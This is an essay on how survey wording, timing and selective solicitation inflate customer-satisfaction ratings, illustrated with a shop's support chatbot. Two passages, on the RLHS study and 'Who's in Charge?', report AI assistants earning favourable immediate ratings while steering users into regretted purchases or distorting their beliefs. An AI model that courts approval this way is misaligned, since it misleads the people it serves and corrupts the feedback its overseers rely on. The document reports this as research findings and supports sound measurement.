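A common survey question asks people how things are "these days" and offers three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. Husser and Fernandez (2015), in *We Are Happier than We Realize*, suspected that many people took "things" to mean the state of the world. In telephone polls in North Carolina, they asked a random group the same question with "in your life" added after "these days". In August 2012, answers scored from 0 to 2 averaged 0.77 with the usual wording and 1.15 with the longer one. Two later polls found nearly the same difference. By comparison, people with household incomes above $75,000 scored only 0.27 points higher than people with incomes below $25,000.

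Husser and Fernandez also asked people to explain their answers. With the usual wording, people more often mentioned problems in society, and those who did were much less happy than those who mentioned their own lives. The three extra words therefore raised the average by changing what people were rating. They also brought the answers closer to what researchers wanted to measure, so a wording that raises ratings is not necessarily worse. The shop's switch from asking about the outcome to asking about the assistant works the same way, but it moves the question further from what customers came for.

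A question's wording can change what people think about, even when the question seems clear. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) analysed the words that 1,581 British adults used in connection with the ladder question. They found that the question makes people think about power and wealth, perhaps because people associate climbing a ladder with getting ahead of others.

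Leading questions suggest an answer. In a small study that Elizabeth Loftus published in 1975, people asked whether they got headaches "frequently", and how often, reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked whether they got them "occasionally" reported 0.7. A prompt such as "How much did you enjoy your chat today?" similarly implies that there was something to enjoy.

### Numbers, labels and agreement

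The numbers on a scale can change what its labels mean. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues reported a German survey that asked people how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose a number from 0 to 5, but when they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, from −5 to 0. People seem to have read "not at all successful" as an absence of success when it was labelled 0, but as outright failure when it was labelled −5, and fewer were willing to report failure.

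A shop could probably raise its average rating by replacing its scale of 1 to 5 with one of −2 to +2, because fewer customers would choose the bottom two options. If it then added 3 to each answer, the new average would look comparable with the old one.

Suppose the shop replaces its balanced labels, "very dissatisfied, dissatisfied, neutral, satisfied, very satisfied", with the unbalanced set "poor, fair, good, very good, excellent". Three of the five options are now favourable, and a customer who used to choose "neutral" may choose "good". That would raise the share of favourable answers, but the average could fall, because some customers who used to choose "satisfied", worth 4 points, may now also choose "good", worth 3. A reader who sees only "82% of customers rated us good or better" can't tell how many of them were merely content.

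Many questionnaires ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree whatever it says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in the 1970s with two opposite statements. About 60% of one random group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. In another random group, 57% agreed with the reverse. The shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

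Because people tend to agree with statements put to them, "The assistant solved my problem: agree or disagree?" will tend to produce higher ratings than "Did the assistant solve your problem, or is it still unsolved?" This matters more when a company changes the format between two surveys, or compares its results with those of a competitor that asks a different kind of question, than when researchers compare groups that responded to the same statements. In that case, the tendency to agree raises every group's ratings.

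### Rating the parts of a poor experience

Uber asks passengers for one overall rating, while the restaurant-booking site OpenTable also asks diners to rate the food, service, ambience and value. In ten experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, people who had a mixed experience, with some good and some bad aspects, gave it a higher overall rating when they also rated its parts. Ratings of good experiences did not change. The increase suggests that people don't simply rely on what is on their minds. If they did, a diner who had to rate terrible service would presumably think about it more and give a lower overall rating.

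The researchers considered two explanations. Questions about the food and ambience might remind an annoyed diner that much of the evening had gone well. Or diners might want to be honest about the bad service without being harsher than necessary. With only one rating to give, they have to lower the overall score to report the problem. If they can rate the service separately and give it one star, they have already made their complaint and can be more generous overall.

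To decide between the explanations, the researchers asked some people to rate only the good aspects and others to rate only the bad ones. Rating the good aspects did not change the overall score, but rating the bad aspects raised it, which supports the second explanation. This result also resembles the marriage experiment, in which people left out what they had already mentioned. However, an open text box also let people complain and did not raise ratings, so giving a separate score seems to matter.

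In the last experiment, the extra questions also made the overall ratings of mixed experiences less useful for prediction, because people expressed some of their criticism in the scores for individual aspects instead. A company that reads all the scores may still learn more than it would from one. But if it publishes only the overall score, or rewards staff on that score alone, it gets a higher but less informative score. People rated imaginary experiences in eight of the ten experiments, although the effect also appeared with experiences they remembered and with a gallery of paintings they viewed.

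The shop's chatbot leaves 3,800 of its 10,000 customers with an unsolved problem. If separate questions about speed, politeness and success led those customers to rate it 0.3 points higher overall, and the other customers' ratings stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.38 × 0.3, or about 0.11 points, assuming everyone responded.

### Who is asking

People adjust their answers to suit whoever will hear them. Schwarz and Strack report that people often exaggerate their well-being when they have to describe it publicly, because they want to make a good impression. A customer may also want to spare someone's feelings, and people can treat machines the same way. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different computer or on paper.

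Those experiments were small, and the computers were much less conversational than today's assistants. Still, an assistant that ends a chat with "How did I do?" may get higher ratings than it would from a plain form on a separate page. The shop could raise its average rating by switching from the form to the question, but it could not tell whether customers were more satisfied or just more polite unless it randomly assigned them to the two versions.

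### Asking for the top score

Staff whose pay depends on ratings can tell customers which score to give. Car manufacturers often tie dealers' bonuses to customer surveys, and salespeople are notorious for telling buyers that anything below the top score counts as a failure.

Salespeople who say that an 8 could cost them money may be telling the truth. Under the Net Promoter Score, for example, an 8 contributes nothing and a 6 counts against the company. A buyer who thought an 8 meant "very good" gives a 10 after learning this. The number now means something different to the buyer, whose feelings about the purchase (*S*) haven't changed. The effect also reinforces itself, because once most satisfied buyers give a 10, an 8 does look like a complaint. Managers can then no longer distinguish excellent service from adequate service.

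Attempts to influence answers can be subtler in hospitals. The national survey of US hospital patients, known as HCAHPS, asks how often staff did certain things, such as explaining what a new medicine was for. Patients choose from "never", "sometimes", "usually" and "always". Public comparisons of hospitals focus on the share who choose "always", as does the part of Medicare's payments based on patients' ratings, so some hospitals have given staff scripts that include the word. A nurse might say, "We always tell you what a new medicine is for." When the survey arrives after discharge, "always" may come to mind more easily than the one occasion when nobody explained anything.

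Such a script can also improve care, since a nurse who has to say the sentence is more likely to give the explanation. The survey results can't show how much of an increase comes from better explanations and how much from the repeated word.

The survey's official guidelines forbid hospitals from encouraging patients to give particular answers. Staff may not tell patients that the hospital is hoping for an "always" or a 10, or that it will benefit from good answers. They also may not ask patients the survey's questions beforehand or offer them anything for taking part. These rules would clearly forbid a plea like the car salesperson's. They are harder to apply to a nurse who uses the word "always" while handing over a pill, because she has not mentioned the survey or asked for anything.

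## How the moment of asking changes the rating

A shop can change its average rating by asking the same question earlier or later. The timing affects which parts of the experience customers remember best and how much they know about the outcome. Customers who know in advance that they will be asked to rate a service tend to rate it lower.

### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and mostly ignore how long it went on. Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman proposed it in 1993 after an experiment that *From Experience to Memory* describes. People watched short film clips without a plot and moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. Their most extreme rating and their final one, averaged together, were the best guide to how they later rated the whole clip. In its simplest form,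 the rule is

remembered experience = (peak + end) / 2.

If the peak-end rule is right, adding a milder stretch to the end of a painful experience should improve people's memory of it. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* recounts the best-known test. People held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another occasion they kept it in for 30 seconds longer while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. Most of them later chose to repeat the longer version. If 14°C water causes pain of 8 out of 10 and 15°C water causes pain of 6 (invented figures), averaging the peak and the end gives 8 for the short version and (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 for the long one, even though the long one contains all the pain of the short one and more.

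In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried this on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. Staff stayed in position so that patients would not notice anything unusual. Patients reported their pain every minute, and rated their total discomfort after the sedatives had worn off.

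| | Usual ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The milder ending led patients to remember the experience more favorably, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and cut the share who gave the worst possible rating from 6.7% to 3.3%. The difference in duration was small enough to be due to chance.

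The two groups in the trial suffered about the same total pain but remembered it differently. Average pain multiplied by duration comes to about 99 units for the usual ending and 97 for the milder one, because the second group also happened to report slightly less pain earlier in the procedure. The trial therefore doesn't quite show that patients remembered more pain as less.

Redelmeier and colleagues hoped that better memories would bring more patients back for later examinations, which can detect cancer early. Over about five years, 53% of the milder-ending group returned, compared with 48% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history and test results.

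### How well the rule holds up

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 estimates of the strength of the peak-end rule. Peak and end together correlated with people's later judgements at 0.58, and duration had almost no effect. But the average of the whole experience predicted those judgements about as well as peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated more strongly with remembered discomfort (0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) did.

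These correlations are hard to interpret because an experience with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too. *Mental effort and discomfort*, which used a demanding mental task, found that average, peak and end each helped predict remembered discomfort. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people had two easier minutes added to the end of an exercise test. Their peak breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in the breathlessness they recalled, and also accounting for the ending explained no more.

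The peak-end rule also seems to apply only for a limited time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that peaks and endings lose influence between three and seven weeks after an event, when people rely more on their general knowledge of such events. It also cites surveys in which people who rated an ordinary day largely ignored how it had ended.

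With pleasant experiences, the beginning can matter more. In *First impressions or good endings?*, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024) had people open boxes of objects with the same total value. The valuable objects were clustered at the beginning, middle or end, or spread evenly throughout. Shortly afterwards, people strongly preferred the boxes that had started well. After a night's delay, they liked the three kinds of clustered boxes equally. A conversation with a support assistant is probably closer to the colonoscopy than to the boxes, since it usually starts with a problem and people are glad when it is over, but the ending can't be expected to decide the rating on its own.

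### Asking right after a success

The doctors in the colonoscopy trial had to change how the procedure ended. A company can get a similar effect by choosing when to ask for a rating, because whatever happened just before the request counts as the end of the experience.

Suppose a customer of the shop wants a refund for a broken kettle. She spends nine minutes explaining this to the chatbot, with her satisfaction at about 4 out of 10. The chatbot then approves the refund, and for a minute her satisfaction rises to 9 and she types "thanks". She spends another ten minutes trying to get a return label, with her satisfaction at 3, and gives up.

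If she follows the peak-end rule exactly, she will rate the conversation (9 + 9) / 2 = 9 just after the thank-you and (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 when it is over. If she weighs every minute equally, she will rate it 4.5 and 3.75. Asking earlier raises the rating in both cases, but by four times as much under the peak-end rule.

Software can easily detect when a customer finishes a task or types a word like "thanks", and show the rating prompt then. Dissatisfied customers may never see it, so the timing changes who answers as well as what they remember.

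### Rating advice before trying it

When the customer typed "thanks", she had been promised a refund but didn't yet have one. A rating at that moment would partly measure how much she believed the promise. In terms of the expectancy-disconfirmation model, she would be rating the service before she could compare the refund with her expectations. A company that makes generous promises normally risks disappointing people, but if it collects ratings early enough, they won't reflect that disappointment.

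In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the moment of asking can change a rating. They asked 200 people to shop for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask a chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

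Half the participants used a chatbot trained on feedback given straight after a conversation. The others used one trained on feedback that took a simulated outcome into account.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A manager who saw only the first ratings would conclude that the two chatbots were equally good. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no detectable link to how well the purchase met their needs. But the purchases were imaginary, and the researchers revealed the outcome within the same session. A real buyer might take weeks to notice that a television lacks 8K resolution, or never notice.

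Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations for signs that Claude could distort users' beliefs or take over decisions that reflect their values, for instance by confirming a doubtful suspicion or telling someone what to do about a relationship. Users gave these conversations more favourable thumbs ratings than usual, but less favourable ratings than usual when they had acted on the advice and showed regret.

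This comparison is between different conversations, so it can't show that the same people changed their minds. It also counts only regret that people expressed in the chat. As *Who's in Charge?* points out, people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so. Their earlier thumbs-up then stays in the data.

### Comparing early and late ratings

Early and late satisfaction ratings can differ because they measure different things, even if both are accurate. *The association between survey timing and patient-reported experiences with hospitals* (Bjertnaes, 2012) cites a study that followed patients after a visit to the doctor. Their satisfaction immediately afterwards depended partly on how the doctor had dealt with them. Two weeks and three months later, it depended partly on whether their symptoms had improved.

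Early ratings tend to be higher. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* (Willner, 2025) compared two surveys at one American emergency department. Patients who answered in person before going home rated their care team 83.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 74.7 for those who answered by post. According to Willner, a 5-point rise could move a hospital up 30 percentile ranks against its competitors.

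Most of that gap may come from how and where patients were asked rather than when. A research assistant approached patients for the in-person survey, and several refused because they were dissatisfied. *Patient satisfaction at and after discharge. Effect of a time lag* also discusses the possibility that patients want to please the staff on whom their treatment depends. *Construction of a questionnaire measuring outpatients' opinion of quality*, a study of 1,007 outpatients, found much higher scores on forms completed at the hospital than on forms completed at home. Among patients who answered at home, those who needed a reminder gave about the same scores as those who answered promptly, which suggests that the place mattered more than the delay.

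Bjertnaes found the same problem in most earlier research. Nearly every study in which satisfaction fell over time had also changed how it collected the answers. His own study used only postal questionnaires, with 10,912 patients from 63 Norwegian hospitals. Scores on three of six scales fell as more time passed after the hospital stay, but only by about half a point out of 100 for every six days. Patients' health made about eight times as much difference. A smaller Swiss study, which posted its questionnaire one, five or nine weeks after patients left hospital, found hardly any effect.

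The largest experiments on timing also found little change in ratings. *When to Ask Customers for Feedback* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials with more than 300,000 customers of South Korean online marketplaces, one for travel and one for clothing. In the travel trial, customers received a reminder to write a review one, five, nine or 13 days after their trip or activity, and each group was compared with one that received no reminder. *When Is the Best Time to Ask Customers for a Review?* reports that next-day reminders made people less likely to write a review and 13-day reminders made them more likely. But the timing had a negligible effect on the ratings themselves.

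This fits the results for the shopping chatbot if delay matters mainly when customers learn something before they rate. A traveller knows how the hotel was by the time she checks out, and will know little more 12 days later. Someone who has just received advice about a tax return may not know for a year whether it was right. The review trials therefore give little reason to trust ratings of AI assistants, which people often give within seconds of reading an answer.

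### Knowing that a rating request will come

Ofir and Simonson (2001), in *In search of negative customer feedback*, found that customers give lower ratings when they know in advance that they will be asked to rate a service, as when a hotel clerk hands a guest a feedback form at check-in. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* describes one of their experiments, with 100 customers of a software-service centre. Customers who didn't know that they would have to rate the service gave it 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who knew gave it 3.7. Customers who expected to give a rating gave lower ones in nearly 90% of the roughly 20 studies that the two researchers ran. They were also less willing to buy or recommend the service.

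Ofir and Simonson found that warning customers they would be asked for a rating lowered their ratings of both good and bad services. Closer attention and more accurate ratings would not explain the drop for good services, whose ratings should then have risen or stayed the same. The researchers concluded that people who expect to evaluate something look mainly for faults while using it, because faults stand out and seem more informative. Telling people to consider good and bad aspects alike did not remove the effect.

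People who started with low expectations were the exception to the drop in ratings when a survey is announced in advance. A shop that warns customers about its chatbot's limits may therefore lower its ratings less by announcing its survey early, although Ofir and Simonson did not test that combination with a chatbot.

People may also find fault because they believe the company wants them to. Ofir and Simonson considered this explanation in 2001 but preferred the one about attention. They returned to it with Yoon in *Customer Compliance with Presumed Market Research Goals*. The lower score means something different under each explanation. If customers notice more faults during their stay, they probably enjoy it less, and felt satisfaction (*S*) falls. If they are only trying to be helpful critics, their stay may be as pleasant as anyone else's, and only the answer (*R*) is lower.

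MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Expectations Effect* reports another finding by Ofir and Simonson, that shoppers who described their expectations beforehand were less satisfied later. This makes it hard for a company to find out whether its service beats expectations, because asking beforehand may lower the rating, while asking afterwards relies on memories the experience has already influenced.

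A surprise rating prompt should produce higher ratings than one customers expect. If so, a shop could raise its average by removing "You'll be able to rate this chat at the end" from its greeting. The effect could also make an established product look worse than a new one. Regular users of an assistant learn that a prompt usually follows and may begin to watch for mistakes, whereas first-time users of a rival don't expect one.

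### What the request does to people who ignore it

Companies often check ratings against behaviour, such as whether satisfied customers renew or upgrade. That check works poorly if asking for a rating changes what people do. INSEAD Knowledge's *Online Feedback Requests Are Effective, Even if Ignored* describes two field experiments on a website that offers a free service and charges for extra features. In the first, 2,038 new users saw a pop-up asking them to rate their experience and 2,064 did not. After eight days, 4.8% of those who saw the pop-up had upgraded to the paid version, compared with 3.7% of those who did not. The difference is large in relative terms, but it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.086).

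The second experiment was about twenty times as large as the first and found a smaller but more reliable effect. After 90 days, 13.84% of users in the prompted group had upgraded, compared with 13.28% of the others. More than four-fifths of those who saw the rating request dismissed it, and these users upgraded about as often as those who gave a rating.

The random assignment shows only that the request increased upgrades overall. It doesn't show that the request works equally well on people who ignore it, because users chose whether to answer, and those who dismissed the request may have differed from the control group in other ways.

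The researchers suggest that the question brought users' opinions of the website to mind and made them easier to act on. Those opinions were mostly good, with 91.1% of the users who answered giving 4 or 5 stars. The website also showed the request only after users had added a product to their online shop, so the request followed a small success. If this explanation is correct, the same pop-up on a website that people dislike might reduce upgrades, but the experiments can't show that.

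Suppose the shop moves the rating prompt to just after the thank-you and, in the same month, starts asking more customers for ratings. The average rating rises because of the new timing, and sales may rise because more people have seen the request. A manager could easily take the higher sales as proof that customers are more satisfied, although neither increase came from better service.

### One conversation, three possible ratings

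The customer with the broken kettle could receive the rating prompt just after she types "thanks", when she closes the chat ten minutes later, or after two weeks. Suppose the chatbot promised the refund within three days and it arrives after nine days.

If asked just after the thank-you, she might give a 5. That rating would measure her relief that the chatbot had approved the refund and her trust that the money would come. The shop could learn from it whether the approval message was clear and reassuring, but not whether the chatbot could produce a return label or keep its promise.

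When she closes the chat, she might give a 3. She now knows how the whole conversation went, and the failed attempt to get a label is fresh in her mind. Of the three ratings, this one best measures what it was like to deal with the chatbot, although it may give too much weight to the last ten minutes. It still reflects her expectation that she will receive the refund.

After two weeks, she might give a 2 because the money came six days late. If it had arrived the next morning, she might have given a 4 and barely remembered the label. So a late rating can be higher or lower than an early one, depending on the outcome. A late rating comes closest to measuring whether the shop solved her problem, but it also reflects the work of the bank and the returns department, which the chatbot doesn't control.

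The shop can't rely on asking the same customer three times, because the first prompt could affect her later answers. She might expect another prompt and start looking for faults. Her first answer could also influence the later ones, since Sinclair and colleagues found that people who evaluated an experience soon afterwards continued to prefer the boxes with early rewards. To measure the effect of timing, the shop would have to randomly assign each customer one of the three moments before the chat begins, then compare the average ratings.

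## Asking mainly the people who are likely to be satisfied

The shop can raise its average rating by showing the rating prompt mainly to customers who are likely to be satisfied, even if its service, the question and the timing of the prompt stay the same. This practice, called selective solicitation, can be hard to tell apart from an honest attempt to hear from more customers, because the people who leave ratings unprompted aren't typical either.

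### How selection changes the average

Suppose that *N*(*r*) customers would give the rating *r*, that the firm asks a share *p*(*r*) of them, and that a share *q*(*r*) of those it asks will answer. The average it can expect to publish is then

published average = Σ *r* · *N*(*r*) · *p*(*r*) · *q*(*r*) / Σ *N*(*r*) · *p*(*r*) · *q*(*r*).

If the product *p*·*q* is the same for every rating, it cancels out and the published average equals the true mean, however few people answer. Otherwise the error is

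published average − true mean = cov(*R*, *p*·*q*) / mean(*p*·*q*).

The covariance in this formula is positive when customers who would give high ratings are more likely to end up in the data.

For example, 60 out of 100 users would give a service 5 and 40 would give it 2, so the true mean is 3.8. The firm asks 90% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied ones. If both groups are equally likely to answer, there are 54 fives for every 12 twos, and the published average is

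(54 × 5 + 12 × 2) / (54 + 12) = 294 / 66 ≈ 4.45.

Nobody's opinion has changed. Readers can't detect the selection from the number of requests, because the firm would also have asked 66 users if it had picked 66% of them at random. They can't detect it from the answers either, because a better service, with 82% satisfied users and even-handed requests, would produce the same mix of fives and twos. Selection can even put a worse service ahead of a better one. A rival that satisfies 80 of its 100 users and asks all of them would score only 4.40.

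Only the ratio between the two groups' chances of being asked matters. Asking 9% of satisfied users and 3% of the others also gives an average of 4.45, so a bigger sample doesn't remove the bias. Any difference in how likely the groups are to answer multiplies this ratio. If satisfied users are also twice as likely to answer, the ratio rises from 3 to 6 and the average rises to 4.7.

A firm could use selective requests to offset angry customers' greater readiness to answer, but it could get the correction right only if it already knew how the silent users felt. Suppose dissatisfied users are twice as likely to answer. Asking everyone would then give an average of 3.29, and the selective requests would give 4.08. To get the true average of 3.8, the firm would have to make satisfied users exactly twice as likely to receive a request.

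### Ratings that nobody asked for

Unprompted ratings tend to come from people with strong feelings. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, collected over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that ratings on most of them cluster at the top of the scale, with some at the bottom and few in between. That pattern might reflect what customers experienced. To find out, a researcher needs to know how customers who never posted felt.

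Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had such data from a large hotel group. The sample consisted of 389,789 stays by members of its loyalty programme who had filled in a private satisfaction survey. The group then invited a random quarter or so of them to post a public review on its website. The rest could still go to the website and write one on their own initiative. Karaman's estimates imply these chances of posting:

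| Private rating (1–10) | Posted unprompted | Posted when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request for a review, guests who hated their stay were over six times as likely to post one as guests who had privately rated it a 7. With a request, they were only 1.6 times as likely. Requests therefore increased posting most among lukewarm guests, who are usually missing from reviews.

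Review requests did not correct the average. At a typical hotel, private ratings averaged 4.41 out of 5. According to Karaman's simulations, public ratings would average 4.49 if the hotel asked nobody for a review and 4.51 if it asked everybody, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are higher than the private average because about 35% of guests had given a 10 out of 10 and only 5% had given a 4 or less, so the extra reviews from happy guests outweighed those from unhappy ones.

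The unprompted reviewers were also more likely to post a rating that differed from the one they had given privately. Among guests who had privately given a 2 out of 10, 40% of the unprompted reviewers posted more than one star, compared with 4% of those who had received a request. The website showed unprompted reviewers the hotel's existing average while they wrote, and Karaman found that their ratings moved towards it. The invited guests didn't see that average, but they also had less reason to change their rating, because the form was already filled in with one based on their survey answer.

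The private average of 4.41 may not represent all guests either, because only about 2% of those who received the hotel group's survey chose to complete it.

### Reminders and coupons

The usual explanation for extreme reviews is that people get more out of sharing a wonderful or terrible experience. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, proposed another, which is that people with middling experiences are quicker to forget about writing a review or to lose interest in it. In their model, each person who is still interested writes a review on a given day with probability *r*. Those who don't write one drop out with probability *φ*. Out of *N* customers, the expected number who write on day *t* is

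*N* · *r* · [(1 − *r*)(1 − *φ*)]^(*t*−1).

Suppose 1,000 guests had an extreme experience and 1,000 had a moderate one. Each day, 5% of the guests in each group who are still interested in writing a review do so. Of the rest, 10% in the extreme group and 30% in the moderate group then lose interest. On day 5, we would expect about 27 extreme reviews and 10 moderate ones. If a reminder just before day 5 revived the interest of everyone who had lost it, we would expect about 42 and 44. The extreme share would fall from 73% to 49%, because most of the guests the reminder brings back had moderate experiences. If guests with extreme experiences were merely more eager to write, or more numerous, a reminder should instead have raised their share under the conditions on the platform the researchers studied.

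That platform was a large European travel site. Between June and September 2017, it randomly assigned customers to get their first reminder one, two, five or nine days after their trip. The data cover 189,842 bookings and 35,238 reviews. Brandes and colleagues compared reviews written equally long after the trip by customers who had and hadn't yet received the reminder. One day after the trip, 55% of reviews by customers who had received it were extreme, compared with 61% of reviews by the others. Over the first four days the percentages were the same.

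The researchers defined "extreme" rather loosely, as a rating of 1, 2, 3 or 6 on the site's six-point scale, so that the share of extreme reviews would resemble those in earlier studies. The result held when they counted 3 as moderate, though with weaker statistical support. Both very good and very bad reviews became less common relative to moderate ones. In most of the comparisons these changes cancelled out, and the average rating stayed about the same.

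A payment can persuade people who ignore a reminder. In *More Reviews May Not Help*, Fradkin and Holtz (2021) analysed a trial that the accommodation site Airbnb ran from April 2014 to May 2016. (Both worked for Airbnb during part of their work on the paper.) The trial included about 654,600 listings that had no reviews yet and whose guest had not written one within roughly eight or nine days of leaving. Airbnb sent an ordinary reminder to the guests of a random half of the listings and offered the other guests a $25 coupon for a review, whatever they wrote.

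The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.17% to 37.01%, and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If it did not change the reviews of guests who would have written one anyway, the extra reviews must have averaged about 4.3. Even with the coupon, most guests left no review, and guests who had complained to customer service about a stay were less likely to review it. If every guest had left a rating, the average would therefore probably have been lower than 4.41.

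Airbnb gained little from these more representative ratings. An extra review brought a listing about 9% more bookings over the next 120 days, but people booked shorter stays, so there was no detectable change in nights sold or revenue. Later guests also didn't seem to find places that suited them better. Fradkin and Holtz attribute this partly to the way Airbnb showed star ratings only after three reviews and rounded them to the nearest half star. They also found that most listings would soon have received a review anyway. A company has little commercial reason to pay for more representative ratings that lower its average if they don't help customers choose better.

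In the trial, the coupon came from the platform. Fradkin and Holtz note from earlier research that when a seller pays for a review, buyers may give a better rating in return, so a shop that copied the trial could see its average rating rise.

### When hotels choose whom to ask

On the review site TripAdvisor, hotels had more control. Its Review Express tool let them upload up to 1,000 guests' email addresses at a time and add a message with the hotel's logo, according to Skift's *TripAdvisor's plan to get another 100 million reviews*. TripAdvisor then emailed those guests to ask for a review.

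*The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the introduction of the tool as a natural experiment. The booking site Expedia had no equivalent at the time, so the study could compare how the same hotels' reviews changed on the two sites after the hotels began sending requests. Any improvement in a hotel's rooms or staff should have affected its reviews on both sites. The study drew on more than 700,000 reviews of over 500 hotels, according to Wang's (2026) account for managers.

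After a hotel joined, the number of its TripAdvisor reviews rose by 34.3% and its average rating by 0.151 stars. The average review became 16.9% shorter. The number of "organic" reviews, which guests wrote without being asked, fell by 15.5%.

The rise in ratings came almost entirely from the requested reviews. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues report that organic ratings rose by only about 0.05 stars, which could be due to chance. A hotel that used to get 100 reviews a month would now get about 134, with 84 or 85 organic and 50 requested. For the average to rise by 0.151 stars while organic ratings stayed the same, the requested reviews would have to average about 0.4 stars higher than the organic ones.

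The requested reviews were also vaguer. People who were asked for a review tended to offer general praise for the staff or the quality of the hotel, while organic reviewers wrote more about things like room equipment, internet speed and parking. Someone choosing a hotel would learn less from a requested review than from an organic one with the same number of stars.

People who had never written a requested review cut back on organic reviews more than similar people who had, so Wang argues that the fall isn't explained by guests using the link in the email for reviews they would have written anyway. The researchers think that requests made reviewing feel less like a voluntary contribution to other travellers. If so, the shop could lose some of its most detailed feedback by requesting reviews.

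The four field studies asked for reviews in different ways, and only one found a clear rise in the average rating.

| Study | Who received the request | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Karaman | Random survey respondents | 4.51 if all asked, 4.49 if none |
| Brandes and colleagues | Customers with no review yet | About the same in most comparisons |
| Fradkin and Holtz | Guests with no review yet, with or without a coupon | 4.41 with the coupon, 4.48 without |
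| Gao and colleagues | Guests whose addresses the hotel supplied | 0.151 higher |

The average rating rose where hotels could decide whom to ask, as we would expect if some of them left out unhappy guests. The Australian apartment operator Meriton did this by adding letters to the start of the email addresses of guests who had complained or seemed likely to write a bad review, so that TripAdvisor's request never reached them. The Urban Developer reports that Meriton altered about 14,000 addresses at 13 properties over nine months in 2015.

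But the table can't establish that selection caused the rise at other hotels. Angry guests may have been so common among people who reviewed on TripAdvisor unprompted that asking every guest would also have raised the average, and made it more accurate. Guests may also have rated a hotel more kindly because it wrote to them under its own logo. The increase was largest for smaller, cheaper and lower-rated hotels, which fits all of these explanations. Such hotels have more unhappy guests to leave out, but they also have more to gain when ordinary satisfied guests leave reviews.

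### Screening customers before the request

A company that doesn't know who is satisfied can ask first and then decide where to send each person. *Soliciting App Reviews*, part of the survey company Qualtrics' product documentation, explains how to do this in a mobile app. The developer writes a question that gauges satisfaction, such as "Enjoying the Qualtrics App?", and adds two buttons. "Rate the App" leads to the app store's rating form or review page. "Share Feedback" opens a Qualtrics survey, whose answers go only to the company.

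With these labels, users at least know where they are going, and those who dislike the app can still choose to rate it publicly. Alchemer's *Mobile App Feedback Software for Better Customer Experiences* recommends a blunter version, which asks "Do you love this app?" and then sends fans to the app store and critics to a survey "instead of a public one-star".

Another page from the same vendor, Alchemer's *Use Case*, describes a brand whose store rating quickly rose from 3.0 to 4.5 stars after it introduced such a question. The brand also used dissatisfied users' answers to improve its app, so some of the increase may reflect better software, but screening alone could have produced all of it. Suppose half the users would give 5 stars and half would give 1. The average is 3.0 if both groups are equally likely to leave a public rating, and it rises to 4.5 if satisfied users are seven times as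 likely to leave one, which seems plausible when the app invites only them.

A separate place to complain may also keep people from complaining in public. The hotel group Karaman studied tried asking guests for reviews on its own website at a random selection of hotels, 151 of them in the United States, before doing so everywhere. Over 120 days, one-star TripAdvisor reviews of those hotels fell by 48% compared with the group's other American hotels, and no other rating changed significantly. Karaman suggests that people who write one-star reviews mainly want to report one awful stay, and see no need to repeat it elsewhere once they have.

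That estimate is shaky. The coefficients imply that the trial hotels received about 27 one-star reviews instead of the expected 50 or so, but Karaman says the trial lasted only seven days. A week of requests seems unlikely to have such a large effect over four months. The hotel group's own website was also public, whereas a private form would hide complaints completely.

Screening misleads the public more than the company. An app developer who sends critics to a private survey still receives their complaints, often in more detail than a one-star rating would provide, and can fix the problems. The critics may benefit too, if someone reads the survey. But a firm that leaves unhappy customers out of its own satisfaction survey deprives its managers of this information.

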